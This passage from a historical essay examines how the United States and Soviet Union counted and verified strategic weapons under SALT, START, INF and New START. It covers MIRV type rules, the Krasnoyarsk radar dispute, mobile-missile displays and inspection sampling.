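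### Counting by missile type

To check the three lower ceilings, each side had to know which launchers held MIRVed missiles, but satellites could not show this. Flight tests were easier to observe.

The negotiators therefore based the count on flight tests. If a country had flight-tested a missile type with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. If a launcher had contained or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted too, apart from those used only for testing and training. An analyst had to identify a launcher's type but not its contents.

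This rule erred toward overcounting MIRVed missiles. According to the National Academies' reprint of the treaty, the Soviet Union had tested its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles both with MIRVs and with single warheads. A silo holding a single-warhead SS-18 therefore counted against the Soviet MIRV allowance. The error disadvantaged the missile's owner, so the other side had no reason to fear it. To prevent further confusion, the treaty required both countries to make any new or converted launcher for MIRVed missiles look different from other launchers.

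Moscow took time to accept the type rule. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* contains a November 1975 draft in which the rule is still an American proposal. According to a footnote, the Soviet delegation had rejected it on instructions from its government.

The rule also depended on each country testing its missiles with the payload it meant to deploy. Carter pointed out to Gromyko in 1977 that a country could test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with MIRVs tested on something else. Gromyko had understood that both sides could tell single-warhead tests from MIRV tests, and he asked since when the United States had been "a technically underdeveloped country". Better sensors would not have removed Carter's concern, because the change would come after the test. Milburn and Watman thought the risk was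 small because changing the warheads alters how a missile flies, and they doubted that Soviet commanders would rely on an untested combination.

### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

Two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine showed that the type rule could have drawbacks. An American intelligence estimate released by The Black Vault counted 120 launchers there in October 1972, all for the SS-11, an older missile. According to the estimate, these missiles were possibly meant for targets in Europe but could reach the United States.

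By September 1976 the two fields had 180 launchers, all of the type that Americans associated with the newer SS-19. Fred Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that some launchers held SS-11s and others SS-19s, with "no hard evidence on the mix". The Soviet delegation in Geneva had just agreed to count all other launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 as MIRVed, but wanted to treat these two fields as a special case. It said more than half of their launchers held missiles without MIRVs.

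A year later Carter asked Gromyko to count all of them. Gromyko called the issue "artificially contrived" and insisted that launchers for MIRVed missiles had visible features that American satellites could pick out. He then agreed to count all the launchers in both fields towards the 820, a decision he described as quite painful. He added that Moscow had taken into account Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on heavy MIRVed missiles.

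If the Soviet statement of 1976 was true, at least 91 of the 180 launchers did not hold MIRVed missiles. Counting all 180 would then have used at least 91 places, or 11 percent of the ceiling, on single-warhead missiles. Otherwise, the United States would have had to trust a Soviet account of what was in each silo, which it could not check.

The rule affected the two countries unequally. Gromyko's confidence in visible features apparently did not extend to American silos, since Soviet negotiators later complained that the Minuteman II and Minuteman III silos looked too alike. But the agreed data listed only the 550 Minuteman III launchers as MIRVed, so the United States did not have to count the Minuteman II launchers as MIRVed too.

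### Telling bombers apart

Aircraft were harder to classify than silos because air forces used the same airframe for several jobs. SALT II listed the existing heavy bombers as the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types (NATO's Bear and Bison). Every aircraft of a listed type counted unless it had "functionally related observable differences" that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to verify those differences by national technical means.

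The words "functionally related" ruled out mere markings. A country could not have exempted a bomber by painting a stripe on it, because the aircraft could still drop bombs, but sealing the bomb bay might have worked if the change was visible from outside. The Soviet Union promised to make such changes to 31 Bisons that it used as tankers, within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The number was significant because the agreed data listed only 156 Soviet heavy bombers.

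The negotiators accepted a weaker test for existing bombers with long-range cruise missiles. These bombers needed only an external difference from others of the same type, and it did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. This was probably cheaper for the United States, which was about to put cruise missiles on some of its B-52s. It also made the distinction less reliable, because an external feature did not prevent a crew from loading cruise missiles onto the other bombers.

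Some aircraft fitted neither test. The Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter, closely resembled the Bear bomber, and SALT II exempted it by name in its existing form. By the time of START I, the two sides could settle such questions by looking at the aircraft up close, and that treaty left out 37 naval Bears as well. According to a treaty summary from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union gave assurances that these aircraft had only maritime equipment, accepted restrictions on where it could base them, and exhibited them to the Americans.

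The Soviet Backfire bomber was harder to deal with. It could reach the United States on a one-way flight, but whether it could return depended on refuelling and on its configuration. Milburn and Watman admitted that skilful camouflage could probably hide a change of configuration. The Soviet Union made separate commitments to restrict production, so the two sides ended up relying on the number of aircraft, because outsiders could estimate that but not the range.

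### Attributing warheads under START I and New START

START I limited warheads directly, but in most cases the two sides still worked out the number from missiles. They attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied:

warheads counted for a type = deployed missiles of that type × warheads attributed to each.

The treaty allowed 154 heavy missiles, which counted as 1,540 warheads at ten each. If the Soviet Union had put only eight warheads on 50 of them, the real total would have been 1,440, but the treaty total would still have been 1,540. By accepting this error, the two sides avoided having to determine how many warheads every missile carried. Inspectors only had to check that the missiles they selected carried no more than the attributed number.

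The count of missiles also followed conventions. Each deployed launcher counted as containing one missile, even if it was empty. When a country stored a missile in separate stages, only the first stage counted as the missile, so nobody had to match up the parts.

A country could have abused attribution by building a large missile, testing it with few warheads and adding more later. The treaty text published by Equipo Nizkor contains two rules against this. A new type received the largest number of re-entry vehicles with which the country had flight-tested it. For some new types, including those with a single re-entry vehicle, there was also a minimum based on how much the missile could lift. To find it, the parties took 40 percent of the throw-weight, divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, and went down to the next smaller whole number. For an imaginary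 missile with a throw-weight of 3,900 kilograms and a lightest re-entry vehicle of 200 kilograms, the calculation is

0.4 × 3,900 ÷ 200 = 7.8.

Such a missile would count as at least seven warheads even if the country had tested it with only one. The count could be much higher than the number of warheads the missile carried, but the rule removed most of the incentive to understate its capacity in tests.

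New START counted the actual warheads on missiles but kept an artificial rule for bombers, counting each as one warhead. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so a literal count would have been zero. The rule still left out most of what a bomber could carry in a war. SALT II had allowed up to 20 long-range cruise missiles on a bomber of an existing type, which New START would have counted as one warhead.

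This error favoured the owner, unlike the errors in SALT II's type rule. The two governments presumably tolerated it because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. Outsiders could at least correct for the rule, because they knew what it was. Semenov (2021) used it to estimate how many warheads the United States had on submarines:

submarine warheads = total warheads − (deployed ICBMs + deployed bombers).

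The subtraction works because American ICBMs carried one warhead each and every bomber counted as one warhead. To illustrate with round numbers, if the total were 1,400 warheads, subtracting 400 for ICBMs and 50 for bombers would leave 950 on submarines.

Semenov also estimated "upload potential", the number of warheads a country could add to missiles it already had. This depends on how many launchers the country has, how many warheads each missile can carry and how many warheads are in storage. Launcher limits restricted how many warheads a country could add if it abandoned the agreement, so they remained useful after inspectors could count warheads.

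### Whether the limits redirected the arms race

Critics of SALT argued that limiting launchers encouraged both countries to compete in everything else. William Perry, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering, gave them strong evidence in July 1979, when he told the Senate that each side had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972 and that SALT I had done nothing to reduce offensive weapons. He still defended SALT II, partly because it committed the two countries to seek real reductions later.

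The SS-19 was the critics' best example. SALT I restricted how much a silo could grow, and American negotiators had expected this to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with much larger ones. But Soviet engineers fitted the SS-19 into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. When American officials raised the matter, the Soviets replied that nothing in the agreement prevented it, and Moynihan agreed. In response, SALT II defined a heavy missile by its weight and payload, and limited the growth of a silo's internal volume to 32 percent, which is what a silo gains if it becomes 15 percent wider at the same depth (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

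Moynihan also thought the agreements gave governments a political argument for new weapons. Within weeks of signing SALT I, Nixon told the Senate that a sound modernisation programme was now equally essential. In 1979 Carter promoted SALT II partly by saying that it would allow the United States to build the MX, a missile with ten warheads. The Federation of American Scientists, which favoured arms control, said at the time that SALT itself had "induced" the hasty American decision to match the Soviets in payload. When *The New York Times* praised SALT II for confining the arms race to specified channels, Moynihan replied that forcing the race into channels would speed it up.

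Warhead numbers did grow, as the critics said, but the launcher limits probably did not cause most of the growth. The United States was already deploying MIRVs before it signed SALT I. According to American briefing notes from May 1972, Minuteman III would raise the force from about 1,100 re-entry vehicles to 2,100, and there were no plans for more land-based launchers. The freeze therefore did not divert American money from silos into warheads. The critics' case is stronger for the Soviet Union, which was still adding launchers when SALT I stopped it, though it was also developing new missiles. Moynihan himself conceded that warhead numbers might have grown faster without the agreements.

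Defenders of the launcher limits could answer that a limit's precision matters less than whether both sides can check it. Without inspectors, a ceiling on warheads in 1972 would have left Washington relying on Soviet assurances about how many warheads each missile carried. If analysts had suspected cheating, they could not have proved it or ruled it out, and the suspicion might have wrecked the agreement.

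This answer is a convincing argument against counting warheads in 1972, but the two countries could have tried to ban MIRV tests instead. SALT II's type rule later depended on observing those same tests. A ban would have been hard to draft, since Colonel Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office had been unable to write one that didn't also cover satellites ejecting film capsules. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, calls the Nixon administration's handling of the issue the "MIRV-Mistake". By the time of SALT II, both countries had hundreds of MIRVed missiles, so a test ban could no longer have kept them from acquiring the technology.

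A limit can also be easy to check but too high to matter much. Moynihan expected the Soviet Union to go from about 5,000 warheads to 12,000 under SALT II without breaking it, and he asked why senators should worry about cheating that might produce 13,000. SALT II did limit growth, because it capped both the launchers and the warheads on each type of missile. By Milburn and Watman's figures, an SS-18 could have ten warheads and an SS-19 six. If the Soviet Union had filled its allowance of 820 MIRVed ICBMs with 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, it could have had 6,152 warheads on them, nearly three times as many as it needed to aim two at every American ICBM silo.

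## How suspected violations were found, argued over and settled

Even with agreed counting rules, American analysts sometimes found things they could not reconcile with the treaties. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm peace research institute, divides their work into stages. Technicians put the raw data into usable form, analysts identify the object or event, and then someone judges whether it breaks a rule. That judgment usually requires evidence from several sources, because one sensor is rarely enough.

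In Washington, suspected violations went through a chain of committees, which the Pentagon described in a paper. *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976) informed the national security adviser that President Ford thought the paper "may answer responsible critics". From early 1973, a working group reviewed the intelligence and decided whether it raised a compliance question. Important or disputed cases went to a more senior committee, the Verification Panel. Only the president could decide to raise a case with Moscow.

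Raising a case told the Soviets something about what American sensors could detect, so a senior intelligence officer sat on the American delegation to advise on what it could safely say. Graybeal, the former American commissioner on the SCC, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that he knew of no case in which protecting a source had stopped the United States from explaining and defending its position. He had helped run the system, so his account was not independent, but the government did raise its most sensitive case, which relied on intercepted radar signals.

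The secrecy caused more trouble at home. Officials showed the intelligence to very few people, and without it, newspapers printed rumours of Soviet cheating. The Pentagon paper admitted that restricting the facts so tightly may have been "somewhat self-defeating".

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The SCC first met on 30 May 1973 and gathered in Geneva at least twice a year. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. It had no neutral members and nobody could issue a ruling, so a question stayed open until both governments were satisfied or stopped pressing it.

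The ABM Treaty required the commission to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". This wording let a government ask about an activity without accusing the other side of breaking the treaty. The commission spent little of its time on compliance questions. It mostly worked on implementation, such as procedures for dismantling old launchers.

The proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, said the Soviets would tolerate even the word "cheating" in a confidential meeting but reacted badly to it in public. Senator Edmund Muskie saw a drawback to this privacy, because the public heard specific charges in the press but only general assurances from the government, and he thought people were more inclined to believe the charges.

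The Soviets also liked to keep the number of complaints roughly equal on both sides. Graybeal thought this was one reason they asked about the derelict Atlas and Titan I launchers, some of which by then belonged to private owners. The complaint had little military substance, but the Americans still had to describe and photograph the old sites.

### The silos that looked like launchers

In early 1973, Soviet crews started building silos of a new design at their ICBM fields. The Interim Agreement had banned new fixed ICBM launchers from 1 July 1972, so the silos would have been a clear violation if they were meant for missiles. They looked suitable for missiles because, according to the Heritage Foundation, they had doors that could be blown away and suspension equipment like a launcher's.

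President Nixon raised the matter with Leonid Brezhnev in Washington in late June 1973, and the two governments exchanged notes into July. The Soviet government replied that the silos were launch-control posts, where protected crews would command the missiles nearby. Some American officials had already guessed this, but the United States could not confirm it at the time.

Over the next eighteen months the Soviets began building more of these silos, each near an older launch-control post. The locations fitted the Soviet explanation, and analysts gradually concluded that it was probably true. They also decided that some of the silos under construction in May 1972 were control posts, so the American estimate of 1,618 Soviet launchers, which had included all the silos then under construction, was probably slightly too high.

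American officials now worried that the Soviets might later convert the posts into launchers. If the whole missile force received them, there could be about 150, enough to add 9 percent to the permitted number of ICBM launchers. Ford had the question raised at a special session of the SCC from 28 January to 13 February 1975. The Soviets repeated that the silos were control posts and could not launch missiles.

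A year later the United States believed the Soviets but kept the case open because analysts had found no visible feature that would rule out conversion, and the Soviets had not agreed to add one. In early 1977 the United States closed the discussion on the basis that the Soviets were using the silos as control posts.

The Soviets had therefore given the correct answer within weeks, but the Americans took another three and a half years to satisfy themselves that it was true. If Nixon had publicly accused Moscow of building illegal launchers in 1973, he would have been wrong. The Heritage Foundation accepted that the Soviets were unlikely to risk installing 150 illegal missiles, but it asked whether they had dismantled the old control posts, which the State Department's published account did not address. If the old posts still worked, the Soviets could more easily have used the new silos for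 another purpose.

### The SA-5 radar

The silos' function became clearer as the Soviets built and used them. Analysts found it harder to determine whether the SA-5 air-defence missile had an ABM role. In 1973, American sensors picked up a signal resembling the SA-5 radar's during Soviet ballistic missile tests. In April 1974 analysts linked the signal to missiles re-entering the atmosphere, and by early 1975 they were reasonably confident that the radar was tracking them.

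The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence radars "in an ABM mode". When the United States raised the Soviet use of such a radar during tests in February 1975, the Soviets answered that it was only a measuring instrument for the tests. A photograph could not have refuted this, because the radar would have looked the same however its operators used the data. The United States had also weakened its case in April 1972 by stating that it would exempt radars used for range safety or instrumentation.

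The activity stopped in late February 1975, and Washington closed the case two months later. The Pentagon remained suspicious because the Soviets had other radars that could have taken the measurements. The Heritage Foundation reported that the Soviets had already conducted more than a dozen tests, enough to collect the data they wanted. But turning the SA-5 into a missile defence would have required much more testing and visible changes to the rest of the system, and the State Department said these had not occurred. The complaint probably ended the practice, though the two governments never agreed on what the radar had been for.

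### Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge new radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported in 1985 that the Soviets had been building it for several years and that American analysts expected it to start working in 1987. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, but this one was deep in the interior and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

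The newspaper blamed the late discovery on cloud and the long Arctic night. This is hard to believe as the main cause. The site is at about 58 degrees north, well south of the Arctic Circle, and a construction site does not move. With the odds used earlier for a silo, one pass a month and a 30 percent chance of a clear view, the chance of missing it for three years is

0.7^36 ≈ 0.000003, or about three in a million.

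More likely, the satellites seldom photographed that stretch of forest, or analysts failed to recognise the early work. Either would mean the calculation's assumptions were wrong.

Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed large radars for that purpose anywhere. American critics of arms control wanted a quick public response. On 5 August 1983, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* complained that the Reagan administration had been "strangely silent". The administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984, and by 1985 its officials described it as the most serious Soviet breach of an arms treaty in a decade.

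They feared that it could direct interceptors in a nationwide missile defence. Less alarmingly, the CIA judged in June 1986 that the radar would close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the Soviets had put it inland to save money and be near transport, according to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010). An inland early-warning radar was still a violation. The CIA report remained secret until 2000, so the public argument went on without it.

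Soviet officials privately knew that the Americans were right about the treaty. Katayev, a senior official in the Communist Party's defence department, wrote in a note of 24 December 1986 that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inward (Katayev 1986). He also recorded that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for tracking objects in space.

The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that in April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a photograph of the radar site from a Swedish commercial company. The photograph let anyone discuss the radar's position without exposing an American spy satellite. That September the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of Congress, scientists and journalists to the site, where they shot more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video.

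On 23 October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that the Soviet Union would halt construction of the radar for a year. Shultz said only dismantling it would be enough. A month later, the five ministers responsible for Soviet arms control policy recommended trying to get American concessions in return. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Moscow wanted the treaty to restrain American work on missile defences in space, but its own violation was making the treaty harder to defend.

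The remaining argument was about how much of the radar to destroy. In September 1988 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze suggested that experts list the equipment and remove only what was incompatible with the treaty. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz to insist on demolishing both antennas and the buildings that held them. They would let the power supply and some support structures stay if these would not help the Soviets rebuild the radar sooner.

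Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze was one of the five ministers who had signed the 1987 recommendation. The admission came more than six years after the satellite found the radar and almost three years after Katayev's note.

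### How much verification was enough

Under SALT, the American standard was "adequate" verification. In a February 1978 report to the Senate, the government conceded that the Soviets might cheat a little without being caught, but said it would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance.

Krasnoyarsk arguably met this standard. The satellite detected the radar about four years before analysts expected it to operate, and a radar cannot shoot anything down without interceptors. But the ABM Treaty restricted large radars because they take years to build, so each year this one went unnoticed shortened the warning time.

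The Reagan administration called for "effective" rather than "adequate" verification and presented this as a stricter standard, but the definition Paul Nitze gave senators in 1988 was close to the old one. He said that the United States should detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it.

John Tower, a chief American negotiator, said in 1985 that satellites were not enough and called for "intrusive forms" of verification. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviets of 14 violations, some of which it rated only "possible" or "questionable". Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, acknowledged that American security had not yet suffered from them. Officials who cared only about military significance could have ignored most of the list, which mattered mainly to those who were judging Soviet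 good faith.

Nancy Gallagher argues in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that technical analysis cannot determine how much verification is enough, and that the choice is political. It depends on how much people distrust the other side, how much they value the limits and what they expect to happen without an agreement. Graybeal had made a related point in 1979, saying that someone who thought a small nuclear force was enough to deter an attack might not worry much about monitoring every provision, while someone who doubted that American forces could deter one would want to check the details.

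The reactions to Krasnoyarsk support her argument. People who agreed on the radar's size and location still disagreed about how much it mattered. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists dismissed it as "a single enormous and vulnerable radar of disputable purpose", while administration officials saw a possible first step towards a national missile defence. But technical facts still restrict the choice, because satellites could not have counted warheads under any standard, however relaxed.

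### The charge that the commission excused cheating

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence under Reagan, dismissed the SCC as a technical forum for ambiguities when "the problem is violations". With Nitze's support, he charged that the Carter administration had settled its concerns "by accepting what has been done in violation of the treaties". Buchheim, however, had said in 1979 that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the activity or new information had removed the concern.

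By then the United States had raised eight questions in the commission and the Soviet Union had raised six. Besides those about the silos, the SA-5, concealment and the SS-19 missile, the questions included the following.

| Question | Raised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet report that it had properly dismantled surplus ABM test launchers | United States | Washington objected to the inaccurate report, though the launchers were already out of use |
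| New ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, 1975 | United States | Both sides agreed that Kamchatka was a test range, where the treaty allowed such radars |
| Late dismantling of old Soviet ICBM launchers, 1976 | United States | Moscow admitted the delay and held back new submarines |
| Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, 1975 | Soviet Union | Washington said it was for verification, space tracking and early warning |
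| Dismantling of an unfinished ABM site in Montana | Soviet Union | The Americans showed photographs from before and after |
| New American early-warning radars, 1978 | Soviet Union | Washington supplied technical information, and Moscow took note |

Perle's charge fits Kamchatka best. In 1972 the Americans had given the Soviets a list of both countries' ABM test ranges that left out Kamchatka, and the Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected it. After the new radar was in place, the United States agreed that Kamchatka had been a test range all along. An older radar at the site gave some support to that position, but the United States had still accepted what the Soviets had already done.

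The late dismantling is the clearest breach. When a new submarine began sea trials, the Soviets had four months to finish dismantling the launchers it replaced. In early 1976 they missed the deadline for 41 launchers. They admitted this before the Americans could complain. They promised to finish by 1 June and to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until the dismantling was complete.

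The State Department said that the Soviets had kept both promises, but the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson called their claim to have finished in June a lie. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* shows that the work was still incomplete that autumn. Of the 67 launchers due for complete dismantling by early October, at least 39 met the full requirements. At the sites of another 20, work was nearly done but some equipment remained.

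Graybeal told the senators that the missed deadline clearly violated the commission's procedures and was the only violation he knew of. A CIA official added that there was no evidence the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. The United States arguably tolerated sloppy compliance, but the Soviets gained little from it and kept submarines in port to make up for the delay.

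Senator John Glenn worried more generally that a president who had spent heavily on promoting SALT II would be reluctant to reveal major violations soon afterwards. Graybeal answered that a president who wanted the treaty to last would raise suspicions early, before they could undermine it. Nixon had raised the silos within months. But the Americans did not bring the SS-19 to the SCC until early 1975, although the Soviets had first tested it in April 1973. Analysts needed time to measure the missile, but Graybeal acknowledged that officials had also been debating how to approach the subject.

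The commission worked well when Moscow had an innocent explanation or could easily stop the activity in question. Krasnoyarsk was harder to settle because the Soviets had to demolish an expensive radar and admit a violation. They did so only after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy and Shultz and Shevardnadze had taken over the bargaining. Years of public accusation may have helped, but Moscow had not given in before then.

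All these cases involve violations or suspicions that somebody noticed. Everard quotes Amrom Katz on the difficulty: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". Eight American questions might mean that analysts caught 80 percent of ten suspicious activities or 20 percent of forty. It is impossible to tell from the list of questions which is closer to the truth.

Occasionally another source gave a partial check on American counts. In 1975 the CIA expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers in service above the baseline of 740. They reported 23, and the CIA then confirmed the figure. The extra launchers were legal, because the Soviets had already started dismantling 34 older ones. Analysts had warned that one more submarine might have gone to sea, but the Americans had still initially undercounted weapons that the Soviets were making no effort to hide.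 Krasnoyarsk is more worrying, because a radar ten storeys high went unnoticed for several years. Analysts could have missed a violation inside an ordinary building for much longer.

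## Where observation from outside was not enough

The Krasnoyarsk radar, which American analysts found in 1983, was too large to move or hide under a roof. By then, the Soviet Union had spent several years deploying the SS-20, a missile that its crews could drive to a new site or park in a garage. Later treaties required governments to display such weapons and admit inspectors.

### Weapons that satellites could not count

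The SS-20 was an intermediate-range missile with three warheads. An official American account, *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), describes it as accurate, mobile, and easy to conceal and redeploy. Its launcher was a heavy vehicle kept in a shelter when at base. A satellite might photograph the same launcher at two places on different days, or miss it at both.

Sharper cameras did not solve this problem. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reprints an American guide to the resolution analysts need: 3 metres to detect a missile site, 1.5 metres to detect a vehicle, and 30 centimetres to identify the vehicle precisely. American satellites could take sharper pictures than that, but they could not show a vehicle that was indoors.

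Cruise missiles were even harder to monitor from outside. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead. It needs no silo, fits into an ordinary shed, and may look the same whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. For long-range cruise missiles carried by bombers, START I (the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) counted every missile of a type as nuclear if that type had been tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988. A later type could count as conventional only if it looked different from the nuclear ones. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever their warheads, so there was no need to tell nuclear ones from conventional ones.

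Satellites could photograph a storage bunker but not count the warheads inside. New START did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons. Morić and Korda estimate that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of these and the United States about 200. Russia says it keeps these weapons in central storage, away from their launchers, but other countries cannot currently verify this.

### Opening the roofs

Cooperative measures are steps a state takes to make its weapons easier to observe from outside. Under the INF Treaty (Reagan Library 1987), either side could request a display at one of the other's bases for road-mobile ICBMs. The other side then had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters and bring the missiles out on their launchers. START I extended the practice to other weapons.

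| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Display begins | Within 6 hours of the request | Within 12 hours of the request |
| Display ends | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Requests per year | Six | Seven, with no more than two for any one base |
| Weapons on display | Road-mobile ICBMs at one base | Road-mobile ICBMs, rail-mobile ICBMs or heavy bombers |

The INF displays were of missiles that the treaty allowed. The treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, a slightly larger Soviet ICBM that also moved by road, so the Soviets could have hidden some SS-20s among their SS-25s. The United States had no road-mobile ICBMs, so in practice only the Soviet Union had to open the roofs over its launchers. Under START I, the United States also had to make displays, because the other side could ask to see all the heavy bombers at an air base except those that couldn't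 be moved because of maintenance or operations.

Both treaties required the host to leave the weapons in the open for at least six hours. The side making the request knew when its own satellites would pass and could time the request accordingly, although cloud might still obscure the view. The notice period was a weakness because a host with too many launchers might have driven the extra ones away before the display began. A launcher averaging 30 kilometres an hour could travel 180 kilometres in six hours and 360 in twelve.

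The INF displays were also temporary, set to end after three years or when a strategic arms treaty took effect, whichever came first. The three years ran out in June 1991, before START I entered into force in December 1994.

### Declared locations

If a side moved launchers off a base before a display, the treaties barred it from keeping them in most other places. The INF Treaty required each side to list its missiles, launchers and sites, and to update the figures every six months. Until their owner destroyed them, intermediate-range missiles had to be in a declared deployment area, at a declared support facility or in transit.

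This changed what a satellite photograph could prove. Suppose, as an illustration, that a country declares 100 mobile launchers and hides ten more, and that satellites find 60 percent of all launchers at any time. Analysts would expect to see 60 if the country complied and 66 if it cheated, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With declared locations, a single launcher in the wrong place is evidence of a violation. If each of the ten hidden launchers has a 10 percent chance of being found in a given year, the chance of finding at least one is

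1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65 percent.

Over three years it rises to 96 percent. The calculation assumes that each launcher is hidden separately. If all ten were in the same shed, satellites would probably find all of them or none.

Analysts still had to rule out lawful movement. An INF missile could be in transit for up to 25 days, and its owner had until 48 hours after the journey ended to report it. The United States might therefore have waited almost four weeks to learn whether a missile on a Soviet road was on a declared trip. The report had to give the missile's position at least once every four days of the journey, and analysts could compare those positions with their photographs.

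START I allowed more movement because a mobile missile that never leaves its base is easy to attack. Each road-mobile base had a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Greece. Inside it were smaller restricted areas, whose shelters could hold no more launchers than the owner had declared. No more than 15 percent of the road-mobile launchers, or five if that was more, could be outside these areas for relocation at once. The rules worked best in peacetime, because either side could announce an "operational dispersal" of any length and suspend displays, inspections and most notifications until it ended.

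The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes such provisions as an "interlocking web" meant to make cheating harder, more expensive or quicker to detect. A government with illegal mobile missiles would have had to maintain them and train their crews away from declared bases, and any of that activity might have given satellites another chance to detect them.

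### Inspectors in the INF Treaty

Satellites could search for undeclared sites, but inspectors had to look inside the declared ones. Moscow had refused inspectors for decades before accepting them under Gorbachev in the INF Treaty. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, each side could visit the other's declared missile bases and support sites, but not its factories, to check the declared numbers of missiles, launchers and equipment. Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed.

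Each side also had a quota of visits to current and former sites. It was 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, a total of 185 visits in 13 years.

Because of the SS-25, the United States needed a permanent presence at a Soviet factory. American inspectors could monitor the gates of the Votkinsk plant, where the Soviets assembled the missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. As The Moscow Times (2012) explains, the Americans had to be sure that no banned SS-20 left Votkinsk inside an SS-25. Satellites could not have checked this, because the missile travelled in a closed canister. Morić and Korda mention weight sensors and X-ray scanners among the equipment at INF production sites.

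The inspectors had an easier job than under a numerical limit, since no missiles were permitted after three years. But they did not account for the nuclear warheads. The owner could remove the nuclear device and guidance equipment before a missile reached the destruction site.

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, but its missile ban had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of having a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range, which led to the treaty's end in 2019. Continued inspections might not have prevented the dispute, because inspectors had no right to visit undeclared sites and could not have measured a missile's range by looking at it. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out.

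### Counting warheads on missiles

START I had nine types of inspection, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. In one type, inspectors looked for the covert assembly of mobile missiles. In another, they visited a base after an exercise and checked that the launchers there, plus those still away, did not exceed the declared number. Every ICBM for a mobile launcher carried a unique identifier. An inspector who found an unlisted identifier, or the same one on two missiles, would have had strong evidence of an undeclared missile.

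START I already let inspectors count re-entry vehicles, so *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) is not quite right to call New START the first treaty to provide for directly counting the warheads on a missile. New START changed the treaty total, which now came from declared warheads instead of attributed ones. In July 2009, the START I rules attributed more than 5,900 deployed warheads to the United States, when the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

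New START allowed 18 inspections a year, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two" visits to sites that had only non-deployed weapons. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile. The inspectors chose one missile, and the host showed them its front section under a cover that hid the design. They counted the bumps in the cover to check the number of re-entry vehicles. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with radiation detectors.

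Inspectors can look at no more than ten missiles a year, but a random sample of that size can detect large-scale cheating. Suppose that a country has 500 missiles and secretly puts one extra warhead on some of them. Inspectors choose each missile at random, and the host cannot change the missile after it is chosen.

| Share of missiles with an extra warhead | Extra warheads | Chance that ten picks find at least one |
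|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 25 | 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% |
| 20 percent | 100 | 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89% |

In this example, a country that added 25 warheads would probably escape detection for a year, but the addition would equal less than 2 percent of the 1,550-warhead limit. A country that added 100 would run a much higher risk of detection.

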